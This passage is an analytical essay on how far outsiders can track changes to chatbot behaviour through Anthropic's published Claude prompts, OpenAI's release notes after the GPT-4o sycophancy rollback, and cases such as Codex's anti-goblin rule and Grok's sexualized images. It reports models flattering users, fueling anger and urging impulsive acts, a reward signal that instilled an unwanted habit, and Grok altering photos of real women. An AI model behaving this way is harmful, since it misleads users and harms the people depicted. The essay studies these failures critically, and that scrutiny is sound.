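Anthropic's own pages provide better evidence. By 27 October 2025, Anthropic had confirmed in its published prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 that Claude may forget its instructions in a long conversation and that Anthropic may add reminders to the end of the user's message. Those prompts did not include the reminders' text. The sentences Fitzgerald quotes appear on the same page, but in the prompt for an older model, Opus 4.1. This supports Fitzgerald's account, although someone inventing a reminder could have copied the sentences from that prompt.

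For Opus 4.1, such a message would have repeated sentences the model had already received at the start of the chat. But the published prompt for Sonnet 4.5 contained neither the ban on opening with praise nor the instruction to evaluate ideas critically. If Anthropic sent Sonnet 4.5 the same message, it was adding those instructions partway through the chat. A diff between the two models' published prompts would have suggested that Anthropic had dropped two rules against sycophancy, when it may only have moved them to later in the conversation.

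Critics disagreed about the remedy. Mowshowitz (2025), in *AI craziness mitigation efforts*, argued that inserted text damages trust and that Anthropic should instead end a chat if it strongly suspects misuse. Fitzgerald objected that users could see the reminder and wanted safety measures to work invisibly. Under that proposal, users would still have noticed Claude's change of tone but would have been much less likely to find out why.

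Anthropic now tells Claude in its published prompts that no reminder will ever reduce its restrictions, but outsiders can't check that without the reminders' text. Other instructions also depend on what a user writes. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can automatically add instructions to the system prompt itself, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude*.

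There is a reasonable case for keeping some of this private. Anthropic makes a similar argument in the Fable 5.1 prompt, which tells Claude not to explain how it recognized a child-safety problem because the explanation would teach people to get around the rule. The argument is weaker for a message whose stated purpose is to help Claude remember its instructions. Codependent AI reports that Anthropic softened the long-chat reminder after users petitioned against it. If it did, Anthropic's pages have no dated version showing the change.

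### Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 compared

Willison's comparison of the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 prompts is a good test of how much outsiders can learn from the published text. It starts with Anthropic's documentation site, which returns any page as plain text if the reader adds a short suffix to the address. Willison's archive on GitHub has a file for each family of models, such as Fable or Opus. Each new prompt in the family becomes a new version of that file, with the date Anthropic gave it. GitHub can then show which words were added or removed between any two versions. Other files track the changes to a single model's prompt between releases.

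GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, writes the archive's automated summaries. It receives each new diff along with both full prompts and lists the most interesting changes. Willison did not want Claude to do this because Claude's own system prompt might affect its assessment of the changes, though Fable 5.1 did write the software and Luna's instructions. Those instructions tell Luna to skip routine edits such as new model names and product lists. This keeps the summaries short, but they could easily miss an edit like the removal of "LLM R&D" from the middle of a product description.

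The largest addition concerned copyright. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) requires Claude to refuse to reproduce song lyrics, poems or passages from books, even if the user rewords the request or pastes in the lines and claims to have written them. Lyrics and poems first published before 1929 are exempt, but Claude must rely on its own knowledge of the date. Willison connected the new section with a lawsuit against Anthropic by Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell, which had been reported only days earlier. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but Anthropic gives no reason for the addition.

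This section was new to the published prompt, but some of its content was not new to Claude. The search instructions that leaked in May 2025 already prohibited lyrics in any form. Anthropic may have extended that rule to chats without web search, or may only have copied it into the published prompt. Comparing published versions can't show which happened.

Anthropic also forbade Claude to draw known characters, logos and album covers, including in code that produces a picture. In the prompt's example, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude recognizes Sonic, declines, and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison sent Claude the parent's request, it declined and offered the axolotl in almost the same words. This is strong evidence that the prompt in Willison's chat included the published passage. It does not show that the passage changed Claude's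 behavior, because Willison did not report sending the request to Fable 5, which might also have refused.

Under the new guidance on illegal drugs, Claude may not explain how to make or distribute them, or give specific instructions for doses and combinations. It should share information that could save a life, such as signs of an overdose and dangerous interactions, and can refer people to three harm-reduction sites: DanceSafe, TripSit and PsychonautWiki. Willison ran a script over all the earlier prompts on record and found that none linked to sites outside Anthropic's control.

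Neither the lyrics section nor the drug paragraph appears in Opus 5's published prompt of 9 November, more than two months later. Opus 5 may have learned the same limits in training or received them in an unpublished block, or Anthropic may apply different rules to different models.

The most worrying change is that Anthropic, according to Luna's summary, dropped its explicit rules against encouraging people to depend on Claude. The rules had barred Claude from thanking users for reaching out, inviting them to continue the conversation or repeatedly saying it was willing to talk. Willison's article discusses the lyrics and the axolotl at length but mentions the dropped rules only in the automated list, as the fourth of five points. One related instruction remains in the new prompt. If a user is ready to end the conversation, Claude must not ask them to stay or try to elicit another message.

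### What a deleted rule can mean

Anthropic may have deleted the rules on dependence because training had made them unnecessary. In 2025, Breunig compared the prompts for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 and found that all the old hot fixes were gone from the newer one. One had told Claude to count letters step by step, because language models often miscounted the Rs in "strawberry". Claude 4 got the answer right without the instruction, and Breunig concluded that Anthropic had almost certainly fixed these problems in post-training.

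Willison's tests of Claude 4 had more mixed results. Claude Sonnet 4 also counted the Rs correctly, both in the app and through the API, where Anthropic's prompt does not apply. Claude 3.7's prompt had also included an instruction for handling altered versions of classic riddles, and Willison tested one in which a male surgeon who is explicitly the boy's father says he can't operate on his own son. Sonnet 4 answered that the boy must have two fathers. It still failed when Willison restored the old instruction, and answered correctly only after several more hints. Anthropic had removed the instruction while the problem persisted, perhaps because the instruction no longer helped.

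The effects of the system prompt and training are particularly hard to separate in sensitive conversations. Anthropic states that it uses both to shape Claude's responses to people with suicidal thoughts, and it may treat emotional dependence the same way. The rules it deleted might also survive in an unpublished block. When Anthropic gave Claude a memory in the autumn of 2025, it added instructions to keep a "professional emotional distance" and watch for signs of dependence, including a user's remark that talking to Claude helps. A user obtained these instructions, and Mowshowitz discussed them. If Anthropic still uses them, people who have memory turned on may be getting stricter rules than the ones it deleted.

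It is unclear whether deleting such rules does harm. Mowshowitz thought the memory instructions would damage many ordinary conversations, and that Sonnet 4.5, one of the least sycophantic models of the time, hardly needed them. Someone who agrees could see the deletion in Fable 5.1 as an improvement. Researchers would need conversations with both models to find out whether Fable 5.1 invites people to keep talking more often than Fable 5 did, but Willison's archive holds only their instructions.

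## What did OpenAI promise after the sycophancy rollback, and has it kept its word?

OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, does not publish its chatbot's prompts, so ChatGPT users depend on what the company tells them about its updates. After its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to tell them more. It has since announced dozens of changes, including small ones, but it did not tell users about at least two others until it had a problem to correct. After about six weeks, it stopped listing known limitations under their own heading. Its promise to block launches over bad model behavior is almost impossible to check.

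### How the update passed OpenAI's review

In its postmortem of 2 May 2025, OpenAI described four kinds of check for a new version of a ChatGPT model. Offline evaluations use fixed sets of questions to measure the model's personality and skills such as math and coding. In spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced model designers talk to the model and judge whether it behaves as it should. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, OpenAI gives the new version to a small group of users and studies their ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use.

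The April update included a reward signal based on users' ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the new version anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

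The update had reached all users by Friday 25 April. In that day's release note, OpenAI described the model as better at "guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it withdrew the update over the next two days.

### What OpenAI promised

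OpenAI made some easily checked promises in its first statement after the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, including one to let users choose among several default personalities. It did this on 7 August 2025, adding four alternatives to ChatGPT's usual manner: Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. In December it added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. These settings help people who dislike ChatGPT's tone, but they don't show whether OpenAI has changed it.

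OpenAI also said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behavior. In September 2025 it revised its Model Spec, partly in response to public input it had gathered through a process called Collective Alignment.

The promises in the postmortem, which followed later that week, bear more directly on regressions.

| Promise of 2 May 2025 | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
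| Treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as launch-blocking, even when A/B tests look good | No, unless OpenAI or its staff disclose a decision |
| Test for sycophancy before deployment | Only where OpenAI reports the results |
| Give expert testers' impressions more weight | No |
| In some cases, let volunteers try a model early, in an "alpha" phase | Yes, if the invitation is public |
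| Announce updates to ChatGPT's models, "subtle" or not | Partly, because a missing announcement shows only when the change comes to light some other way |
| Explain the known limitations of incremental updates | Yes, apart from limitations that OpenAI knows about and leaves out |

OpenAI made the promise about announcements twice, and the second version was weaker. Near the end of the postmortem, it promised only to "try to communicate even subtle changes" that could meaningfully affect how people use ChatGPT. This wording lets OpenAI decide which changes are meaningful. OpenAI had just misjudged the April update, which it did not proactively announce because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

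The promise of an alpha phase is also loosely worded, since OpenAI planned it only "in some cases". Its release notes don't invite volunteers to try an unreleased chat model. OpenAI cites "early testers" in its notes on GPT-5.2 and several other models but doesn't say who they were or whether ordinary users could have joined them. Enterprise and education customers got an early-access switch for GPT-5.1 in November 2025, but paying individuals were already getting the model by then.

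### Two sets of release notes

OpenAI keeps separate release notes for its models and for ChatGPT as a product. It added 31 entries to the Model Release Notes between 12 May 2025 and 18 August 2026. Thirteen covered the introduction of a model or the release of an existing one in a new place, four covered retirements, and four covered revisions of the Model Spec. The other ten covered changes to something people were already using, such as a model's tone, instructions or thinking time.

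Those ten entries leave out several important updates. Some appear only in the ChatGPT release notes, which omit changes that OpenAI logged on the other page. The table gives examples.

| Date | Change | Model Release Notes | ChatGPT release notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2025 | New instructions for GPT-4o on when to generate images | Yes | No |
| 6 June 2025 | Rollback of an o4-mini update | Yes | No |
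| 15 August 2025 | Warmer default personality for GPT-5 | No | Yes |
| 12 November 2025 | Launch of GPT-5.1 | No | Yes |
| 22 January 2026 | New personality prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant | Yes | Yes |
| 24 June 2026 | Changes to how GPT-5.5 Instant handles advice and disagreement | No | Yes |
| 6 August 2026 | New version of GPT-5.6 Sol for chat | No | Yes |
| 29 October 2026 | Less flattery from GPT-6 for some users | Yes | No |

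Oddly, OpenAI recorded the retirement of GPT-5.1 Instant in the Model Release Notes but not its introduction. In August 2025, it named a third site as the place for all future announcements about its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI never promised to put everything on one page, so scattering the notices doesn't break its word. But someone who checked only the Model Release Notes to see whether ChatGPT had changed last week could easily conclude that it had not.

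Even a complete announcement may leave users unsure whether it applies to them. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, but not in Codex or in Work, a mode for longer tasks. From then on, two versions of the model had the same name within the same product.

The dates on OpenAI's entries are not fully reliable either. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, an outside copy of the Model Release Notes, records when its software first detected each entry. It detected the note on GPT-6's flattery on 29 October 2026, the date OpenAI gave it. But it did not detect a Model Spec entry with the same date until 6 November, although it had found another new entry on the page on 2 November. Similarly, it detected an entry dated 24 November that day, but one dated 23 November only on 3 December. Releasebot may have missed the late entries at first, but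 the more natural explanation is that OpenAI posts some entries days after the date they carry, which would make its disclosures look more prompt than they were.

Entries can also be missing from later copies of the release notes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — ریلیز نوٹس*, a machine translation of the ChatGPT release notes into Urdu, has an entry for the launch of GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, but the English page had no such entry at the end of October. An audit of the current pages can therefore undercount what OpenAI announced. Willison's archive keeps every version of Claude's prompts, and outsiders need a similar archive of OpenAI's release notes to hold the company to them.

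### Changes that users learned about late

On 6 June 2025, five weeks after the postmortem, OpenAI announced in a single sentence that it was rolling back an update to o4-mini, a small reasoning model. It had deployed the update less than a week earlier to improve the length of the model's responses. Its automated monitoring then detected an increase in "content flags", presumably messages its systems had marked as possible rule violations.

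Neither set of release notes has an entry for the original deployment. As far as those pages show, users learned of the update only when OpenAI withdrew it. The update adjusted the length of answers, which is the kind of subtle change OpenAI had promised to announce. In OpenAI's favor, monitoring caught the problem this time, and the company disclosed it when it could have reversed the update quietly.

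The cut in thinking time in January 2026 is a clearer lapse. Since September 2025, paying users had been able to choose how long GPT-5 thought before it answered. OpenAI made a level called Standard the default and kept the previous default for Plus subscribers as an option called Extended. OpenAI knew from 10 January about its deliberate cuts to Standard and the still faster Light level, but over the next three weeks it published notes about dictation, memory, voice and age prediction without mentioning them. Its silence about an accidental cut to Extended is understandable, since it couldn't announce a mistake before noticing it.

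When OpenAI disclosed the cuts on 4 February, it also said it had reduced Standard again the day before. Users who had chosen Extended to get the longer thinking that used to be the default had the most reason to complain. Until the February entry, they could have blamed a weak answer on their question, chance or the model, because the release notes didn't mention the cuts.

OpenAI could argue that thinking time is a setting and that it had promised to announce only updates to models. In the February entry it described such adjustments as periodic and based on ongoing experiments, which makes the omission more worrying because it implies that there were or will be other adjustments. No other entry in either set of notes since September 2025 reports a cut to an existing model's thinking time. Under the weaker version of its promise, OpenAI would need to argue that less thinking doesn't meaningfully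 change how people interact with ChatGPT. Yet it made the cut because it had seen that users preferred faster responses, so it evidently expected them to notice the difference.

OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations is a more complicated case. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI reported that its router had been sending parts of some conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to reasoning models, and referred readers to a recent blog post about the practice. Neither set of release notes had mentioned the routing before, and OpenAI did not say when it had begun.

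In the October entry, OpenAI announced that the router would start sending conversations with distressed users to GPT-5 Instant whenever the user had selected automatic routing or any model that doesn't reason before answering. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Instant to recognize distress, calm the conversation and direct people to crisis services. It now considered the model as good as GPT-5 Thinking at these conversations, and much faster.

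GPT-4o was such a model. OpenAI had restored it to the menu for all paying users in August, after the launch of GPT-5. A subscriber who had chosen to return to GPT-4o could now receive an answer from GPT-5 Instant in the middle of a painful conversation. OpenAI said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but few people in distress are likely to think of asking.

A blog post satisfies OpenAI's promise to communicate, since the company never said where its announcements would appear. It is less useful to someone trying to explain a sudden change of tone, who needs to know that routing exists, that it overrides the choice of model, and roughly what triggers it. OpenAI had published all of this in one place by October, but only after routing had begun. Routing continues in some form, since ChatGPT can still switch models automatically for safety.

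OpenAI announced changes to its prompts more quickly. Ten days after the postmortem, it reported that it had edited GPT-4o's system instructions to make the model call its image tool when a user wanted a picture. On 22 January 2026, it also announced an edit to GPT-5.2 Instant's personality prompt. Because OpenAI had said that it changed the prompt, a user who noticed a chattier GPT-5.2 in late January could trace the new tone to that change with some confidence.

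Without the wording, that user could not investigate further. On 10 February, 19 days later, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant again and described the result as "more measured and grounded in tone". This looks like a correction of the January edit, but OpenAI did not connect the two. The February update also reached the API, where ChatGPT's instructions don't apply, so OpenAI had probably retrained the model. If OpenAI had published the prompt, outsiders could have checked whether it also withdrew the January wording.

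### The missing limitations

For a short time OpenAI did explain known limitations. On 7 June 2025 it warned that an update to ChatGPT's voice mode might cause small drops in audio quality and that the voice would, in rare cases, produce sounds resembling advertisements, gibberish or background music. Three days later it listed features, such as image generation, that did not yet work with a new model, o3-pro. On 13 June it told users that an improved search feature might give longer answers and display its reasoning for simple questions.

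Each of these entries has a separate heading for limitations. No earlier entry in the Model Release Notes, going back to July 2024, has one, so the promise very likely prompted these headings. No later entry in the ChatGPT release notes, up to 30 October 2026, has one. Neither does any later entry in the Model Release Notes, up to 24 November 2026, if Releasebot's copies of the latest entries are complete. Of the ten entries in the Model Release Notes on changes to existing products, only the one on voice has the section that OpenAI promised.

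OpenAI sometimes mentions limitations without a heading. In July 2025 it warned that study mode could behave inconsistently. In September it warned that Pulse, which prepares daily updates, might offer tips for projects the user had already finished. In October 2026 it noted that transcripts of uploaded audio may contain errors. But these caveats concern new features. When OpenAI updates the models people talk to, it lists almost nothing but improvements.

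OpenAI's launch posts do not obviously make up for this. *Introducing GPT‑6 Sol and Luna*, from September 2026, has headings for factuality, coding, collaboration style, alignment and pricing, but none for limitations.

Users more often learn of a fault when OpenAI announces a fix. When it introduced a warmer personality for GPT-5, it cited user feedback and described the first one as too reserved. It praised GPT-5.3 Instant's conversational flow at launch on 3 March 2026, then announced on 16 March that the model would use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…". In May it promised fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers from GPT-5.5 Instant. These notes are informative, and the one about teasers is unusually concrete, with three examples of the unwanted phrasing. But they reach users after the time when a warning would have helped most.

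OpenAI once gave a good reason for its vague release notes. In August 2024, it jokingly announced "Bug fixes and performance improvements" to GPT-4o, then admitted that it could not explain exactly how the model's answers had changed because measuring and describing such differences was still a research problem. This is believable, since each update combines many small adjustments and OpenAI may see only their combined effect. But its 2025 promise covered only the limitations it knew about, and it almost certainly knew of some in at least one of the chat models it updated after mid-June 2025.

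A list of limitations would have been useful in April 2025, even though OpenAI had no measurement of sycophancy to report and could at most have published that some testers found the model's manner slightly off. A user who noticed strange flattery on 26 April would have had a reason to suspect the update, and OpenAI would have had to put its testers' doubts in writing before the launch.

### Tests for sycophancy

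The best public evidence that OpenAI tests its updates for sycophancy is its release note of 15 August 2025 on GPT-5's warmer personality. OpenAI reported that the new personality showed no increase in sycophancy over the old one on the internal tests described in GPT-5's system card. It also kept its promise to announce subtle changes, telling users to expect small acknowledgments such as "Good question" and "Great start" and saying that the differences "should feel subtle".

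This is an improvement on April. OpenAI had a test for sycophancy, ran it on a minor update and published the result. It also took the risk seriously enough to explain to users how warmth differs from sycophancy, while again changing a model's personality in response to their feedback.

The result is less reassuring than it first appears because OpenAI compared the new personality only with the previous one. If it judges every update this way, a series of increases in sycophancy too small for the test to detect could add up to a large one. The entry also includes no score, so readers can't tell how close the two versions were.

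In the August entry, OpenAI also defined sycophancy more narrowly than it had in May, as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere". In the May postmortem, it had stressed that besides flattering people, the April model fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, which a model can do without complimenting anyone. The August definition may be a simplification for a general audience, and the tests may cover more than flattery. If they don't, they would miss the behavior that made the April update dangerous.

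OpenAI did not report another sycophancy result in either set of release notes. The omission matters most for 24 June 2026, when OpenAI changed GPT-5.5 Instant to "adapt more effectively instead of repeating its original approach" when users push back on an answer. This is an improvement if the user is right, but a model that adapts when the user is wrong may be giving in, which is a central form of sycophancy. OpenAI could have shown whether this was happening by reporting how often the updated model abandoned a correct answer under pressure. It did not say in the note whether it had measured this.

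OpenAI now publishes some safety results for updates that don't change a model's name. It issued a separate safety document for its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, but never issued one for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. In the GPT-5.6 document, OpenAI reported results from disallowed-content tests, which it built from conversations representative of difficult cases in real use. It chose cases that its existing models had not yet answered ideally, so the error rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use.

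According to the GPT-5.6 system card, the main score for these tests shows whether the model avoided output that OpenAI's policies forbid. That is a sensible measure for instructions on building a weapon but a poor one for sycophancy, because a reply can flatter a user or praise a foolish business plan without containing anything forbidden. A chatbot could therefore become much more sycophantic while its score stayed the same.

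### Flattery in GPT-6 and the promise to block launches

Sycophancy returned in a much smaller form in October 2026. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 in ChatGPT's chat mode on 7 October, and the next day extended it to the free plan and Go, its cheapest subscription. The announcement dealt mostly with interactive charts and other visual elements. On 29 October, according to Releasebot, OpenAI updated the model to "give more concise responses and reduce overly flattering language".

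The update went to free and Go users and to people who had not signed in. Plus and Pro subscribers received it only in the fallback model they get when they run out of GPT-6 messages. OpenAI said that their main model had not changed. This is more precise than most of its notes and would help outsiders compare the two groups, but OpenAI did not explain why it treated them differently. Paying subscribers use a different model, GPT-6 Sol, which may have flattered them less to begin with.

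For about three weeks, OpenAI gave free users a model that it came to regard as too flattering. On 11 October, midway through that period, *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, described OpenAI's growing efforts to make ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong. The company had also presented GPT-6 Luna, the model for free users, as sharing the alignment advances of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time.

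Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI broke its promise to treat personality problems as launch-blocking. The company may have tested GPT-6 for flattery and missed the problem, as in April 2025. Or it may have seen some flattery and judged it too mild to justify a delay, which would be reasonable if the worst effect was a few unnecessary compliments. The note contains no examples or measurements that would help distinguish these explanations. OpenAI's postmortem and release notes also give no threshold for blocking a launch, so outsiders cannot show that a particular model should have failed.

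The wording of the promise gave OpenAI some discretion. OpenAI said in its postmortem that it would "formally consider" behavior problems as blocking concerns. In the next sentence, it committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. A reviewer who considered GPT-6's flattery and approved the launch anyway would have kept the first commitment but might have broken the second.

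Some evidence suggests that OpenAI has made its reviews stricter. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that takes place before its staff use a model. In May 2025, its evaluations of hallucination and deception had mostly tracked progress and did not directly block a launch. Requiring a model to pass a test before staff can use it is a stronger safeguard, at least on paper, and the test comes earlier than OpenAI had promised.

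It is unclear whether this process covers how a chatbot treats its users. OpenAI mentions it alongside monitoring of everything the model does, including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This suggests a concern with models that might deceive their operators or act without permission. A model could pass such an evaluation and still praise users' bad ideas.

The o4-mini rollback is weaker evidence of stricter reviews, because OpenAI withdrew that update after it had reached users. The rollback shows that monitoring worked, but OpenAI's promise was about how it decides whether to launch an update.

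OpenAI also changed the standard by which outsiders might judge ChatGPT's personality. On the day it announced the fix for GPT-6's flattery, it revised the Model Spec around five values, including "honesty and transparency" and "care", and retired most of the detailed guidance on style. Sycophancy presumably still conflicts with both values, but critics will find it harder to prove that excessive opening praise violates a general commitment to care than that it violates a detailed rule.

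## Have outsiders found harmful changes by reading published prompts?

Outsiders have seldom discovered a harmful change by reading a prompt. In their clearest success, X users read Grok's unprotected instructions and found a February 2025 edit that shielded Musk and Trump. Babuschkin said xAI reversed the edit as soon as people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025). Prompt wording also mattered in three episodes that peaked in 2026, but each time people had noticed the behavior first.

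### The rule against goblins

Unlike ChatGPT, OpenAI's coding tool Codex is open source, so anyone can read the instructions it sends to a model. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April 2026. By 28 April, when Willison (2026) quoted it, readers had found this rule in the Codex files: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures". The only exception was for creatures clearly relevant to the user's request. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* notes that OpenAI included the rule twice.

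The files contained no explanation for the line. Gizmodo considered whether the creatures were canary words, which a company plants in a prompt to detect attacks, but thought random words would suit that purpose better. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, guessed that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot. Barron Roth, a Google employee, searched chat logs from agents running on GPT-5.5 and found one that had used "goblin" several times in a single day. Nick Pash, who works on Codex at OpenAI, replied that this was "indeed one of the reasons". Outsiders had very quickly connected the strange line to a real habit of the model, but they needed records of its behavior as well as the text of the prompt.

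Outsiders could not have found the cause, which lay in training. OpenAI explained it the next day in *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users were complaining that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had run into a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time, and it doesn't say how common either word had been.

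After the launch of GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger increase in mentions of goblins. This time OpenAI found that the mentions clustered among people who had chosen the Nerdy personality, one of the options it had added to ChatGPT in August 2025. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

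Nerdy's system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which explained part of the difference. OpenAI also found a fault in the reward signal it had designed to train the personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the signal scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

OpenAI applied this signal only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which training rewards playful answers, some of which contain creatures, so the model writes more such answers. OpenAI then reuses some of the model's answers as examples in later training, which strengthens the habit. It found many goblins and gremlins among the examples used for GPT-5.5, and in further checks it found the raccoons, trolls, ogres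 and pigeons that appear in the Codex rule.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. Staff noticed the goblins as soon as they tested that model in Codex, and they added the rule as a patch. The rule that readers discovered in April was therefore a fix for a fault OpenAI already knew about, and they found it more than five months after the fault first became visible. The fix covered only Codex, so people who used GPT-5.5 through other software, as Roth did, would not have received it.

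An occasional mention of goblins does little harm, but the fault resembles the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic. In both cases, OpenAI rewarded a kind of answer and the model also picked up an unwanted habit. If the habit had been flattery this time, a line in the prompt forbidding it would have been a valuable clue, though a late one.

The discovery probably prompted OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI had measured the increase in November but published its account one day after the rule became a joke online. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) connects the two events, although OpenAI doesn't give the publicity as its reason. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the goblin rule, so that users could see what the rule suppressed. This works because Codex keeps a copy of its instructions on the user's computer. People who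 read Claude's or Grok's published prompts can't remove a line from the prompt that the company's chatbot uses.

### The length limit in Claude Code

In the same month, Anthropic traced part of Claude Code's decline to a line in the tool's prompt. The line limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final response, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic wrote it because the upcoming Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy. The line passed several weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic released it with the model on 16 April 2026. Anthropic removed it four days later because of the 3% drop, which affected both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6.

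Anthropic's public pages leave out Claude Code's prompt. If Anthropic had posted this line on the first day, a reader would have correctly predicted shorter answers. A careful reader might also have worried about the 25-word limit on text between steps, because the exception for tasks that need more detail seems to cover only final responses. Under that limit, a model might leave out part of a plan that would have helped it later. Anthropic doesn't explain why the line hurt coding, so this worry would have been a guess.

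A reader of the prompt could not have predicted how large the effect would be or been sure whether it would help or hurt, since many programmers would welcome a tool that talks less. Anthropic could test the line on the actual models and still missed the harm for weeks. The harm also came from the line's combination with other prompt changes, so someone who judged the line alone could reasonably have thought it safe.

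Publication might even have misled people. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, six weeks before it added the line. Frustrated users who saw a diff on 16 April could easily have blamed the line, but it could explain at most the last four days of trouble. Opus 4.7 was also released that day, which would have made any change in quality harder to attribute.

The other two causes were not in the prompt. Anthropic told users about one of them, a lower default reasoning effort, in a message inside the product. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and anyone who connected the problem to the new default could raise the setting again. Most kept the new default, however, and Anthropic took 34 days to restore the old one. This change lasted longer than either of the others, even though Anthropic had disclosed it.

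Outsiders had no published text that would show them the bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and an unrelated change to how the tool displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. Willison often leaves sessions idle for an hour or longer, which triggered the bug, and he had 11 such sessions open when he commented on Anthropic's postmortem. He concluded that two months of complaints had been based on real problems with the software around the models.

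Anthropic says the people who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples online made it possible to find and fix the problems. Their reports described what Claude Code did. Anthropic's remedies also focus on behavior. It promised to run a broad set of tests, for each model, on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to introduce riskier changes gradually. It also promised to explain product decisions on X and GitHub, but it did not promise to publish the prompt. Better tests would probably help more than extra readers when a line looks as harmless as this one.

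### Permissive wording in Grok's prompt

Grok's sexualized images are a more serious case, and here the relevant text was public. Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed by the law firm for a woman whose photograph Grok had altered, describes a major change on 24 December 2025, when all X users became able to create or edit pictures by tagging @grok. This had previously required a paid subscription. Users flooded the bot with requests to undress real people. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women.

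People noticed the problem from the images themselves rather than from published prompts. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on 5 January, examined more than 20,000 of Grok's images and 50,000 requests. It found people in minimal clothing in 53% of the images. In 2%, a Google model classified the people shown as appearing to be 18 or younger.

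On 7 January, about two weeks after the feature opened to everyone, Salvaggio (2026) pointed to permissive wording in Grok's public instructions in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*. In general terms, the wording discouraged Grok from assuming that a person was a minor based on certain common words. Salvaggio may not have been the first to notice it.

The wording was older than the scandal. xAI last updated its prompt repository on 18 November 2025, so anything people read there in January had been public for at least seven weeks. *Safety Instructions* (pre63, 2025), a copy saved by a GitHub user, contains the same wording and was last active on 9 December. It may derive from a prompt used before July 2025, because it lacks the sentence about "independent analysis" that xAI added that month. But the user doesn't say where the copy came from, so it is weak evidence for an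 earlier date.

It is much less clear that the wording affected the images. Salvaggio argued that the wording might make Grok less likely to apply its rules against child abuse material, and might even draw the model's attention to the words it mentioned. This is plausible but Salvaggio didn't test it. Salvaggio also described the wording as an instruction for generating images, but in pre63's copy it appears in a general list about answering requests and doesn't mention images. The same copy explicitly prohibits child sexual abuse material, including fictional depictions.

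The timing also suggests that the wording was not the main trigger. If the live prompt matched the public one, the wording had been in place for at least five weeks before the surge in late December. The feature became available to more people on 24 December. City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) instead links the surge to the release of Grok 4.1 on 17 November, but the estimates of image numbers cover late December and early January. The behavior was also not entirely new. Berger Montague describes a reporter who got topless videos of a celebrity from Grok in August 2025 without asking for nudity. The wording may still have made Grok more likely to comply with the later requests.

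Outsiders could not see the rest of Grok's safeguards. In PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, policy researcher Riana Pfefferkorn said she could not see the company's internal safety systems. xAI reported that, in one internal test, Grok 4.1 answered only 5% to 7% of requests that broke xAI's own policy, but requests to sexualize adults may not have counted as violations. Dodds's *Inside Grok's pivot to porn* reports a broader explanation than any prompt, former employees' allegation that the scandal resulted from Musk's drive to win the market for sexual AI content.

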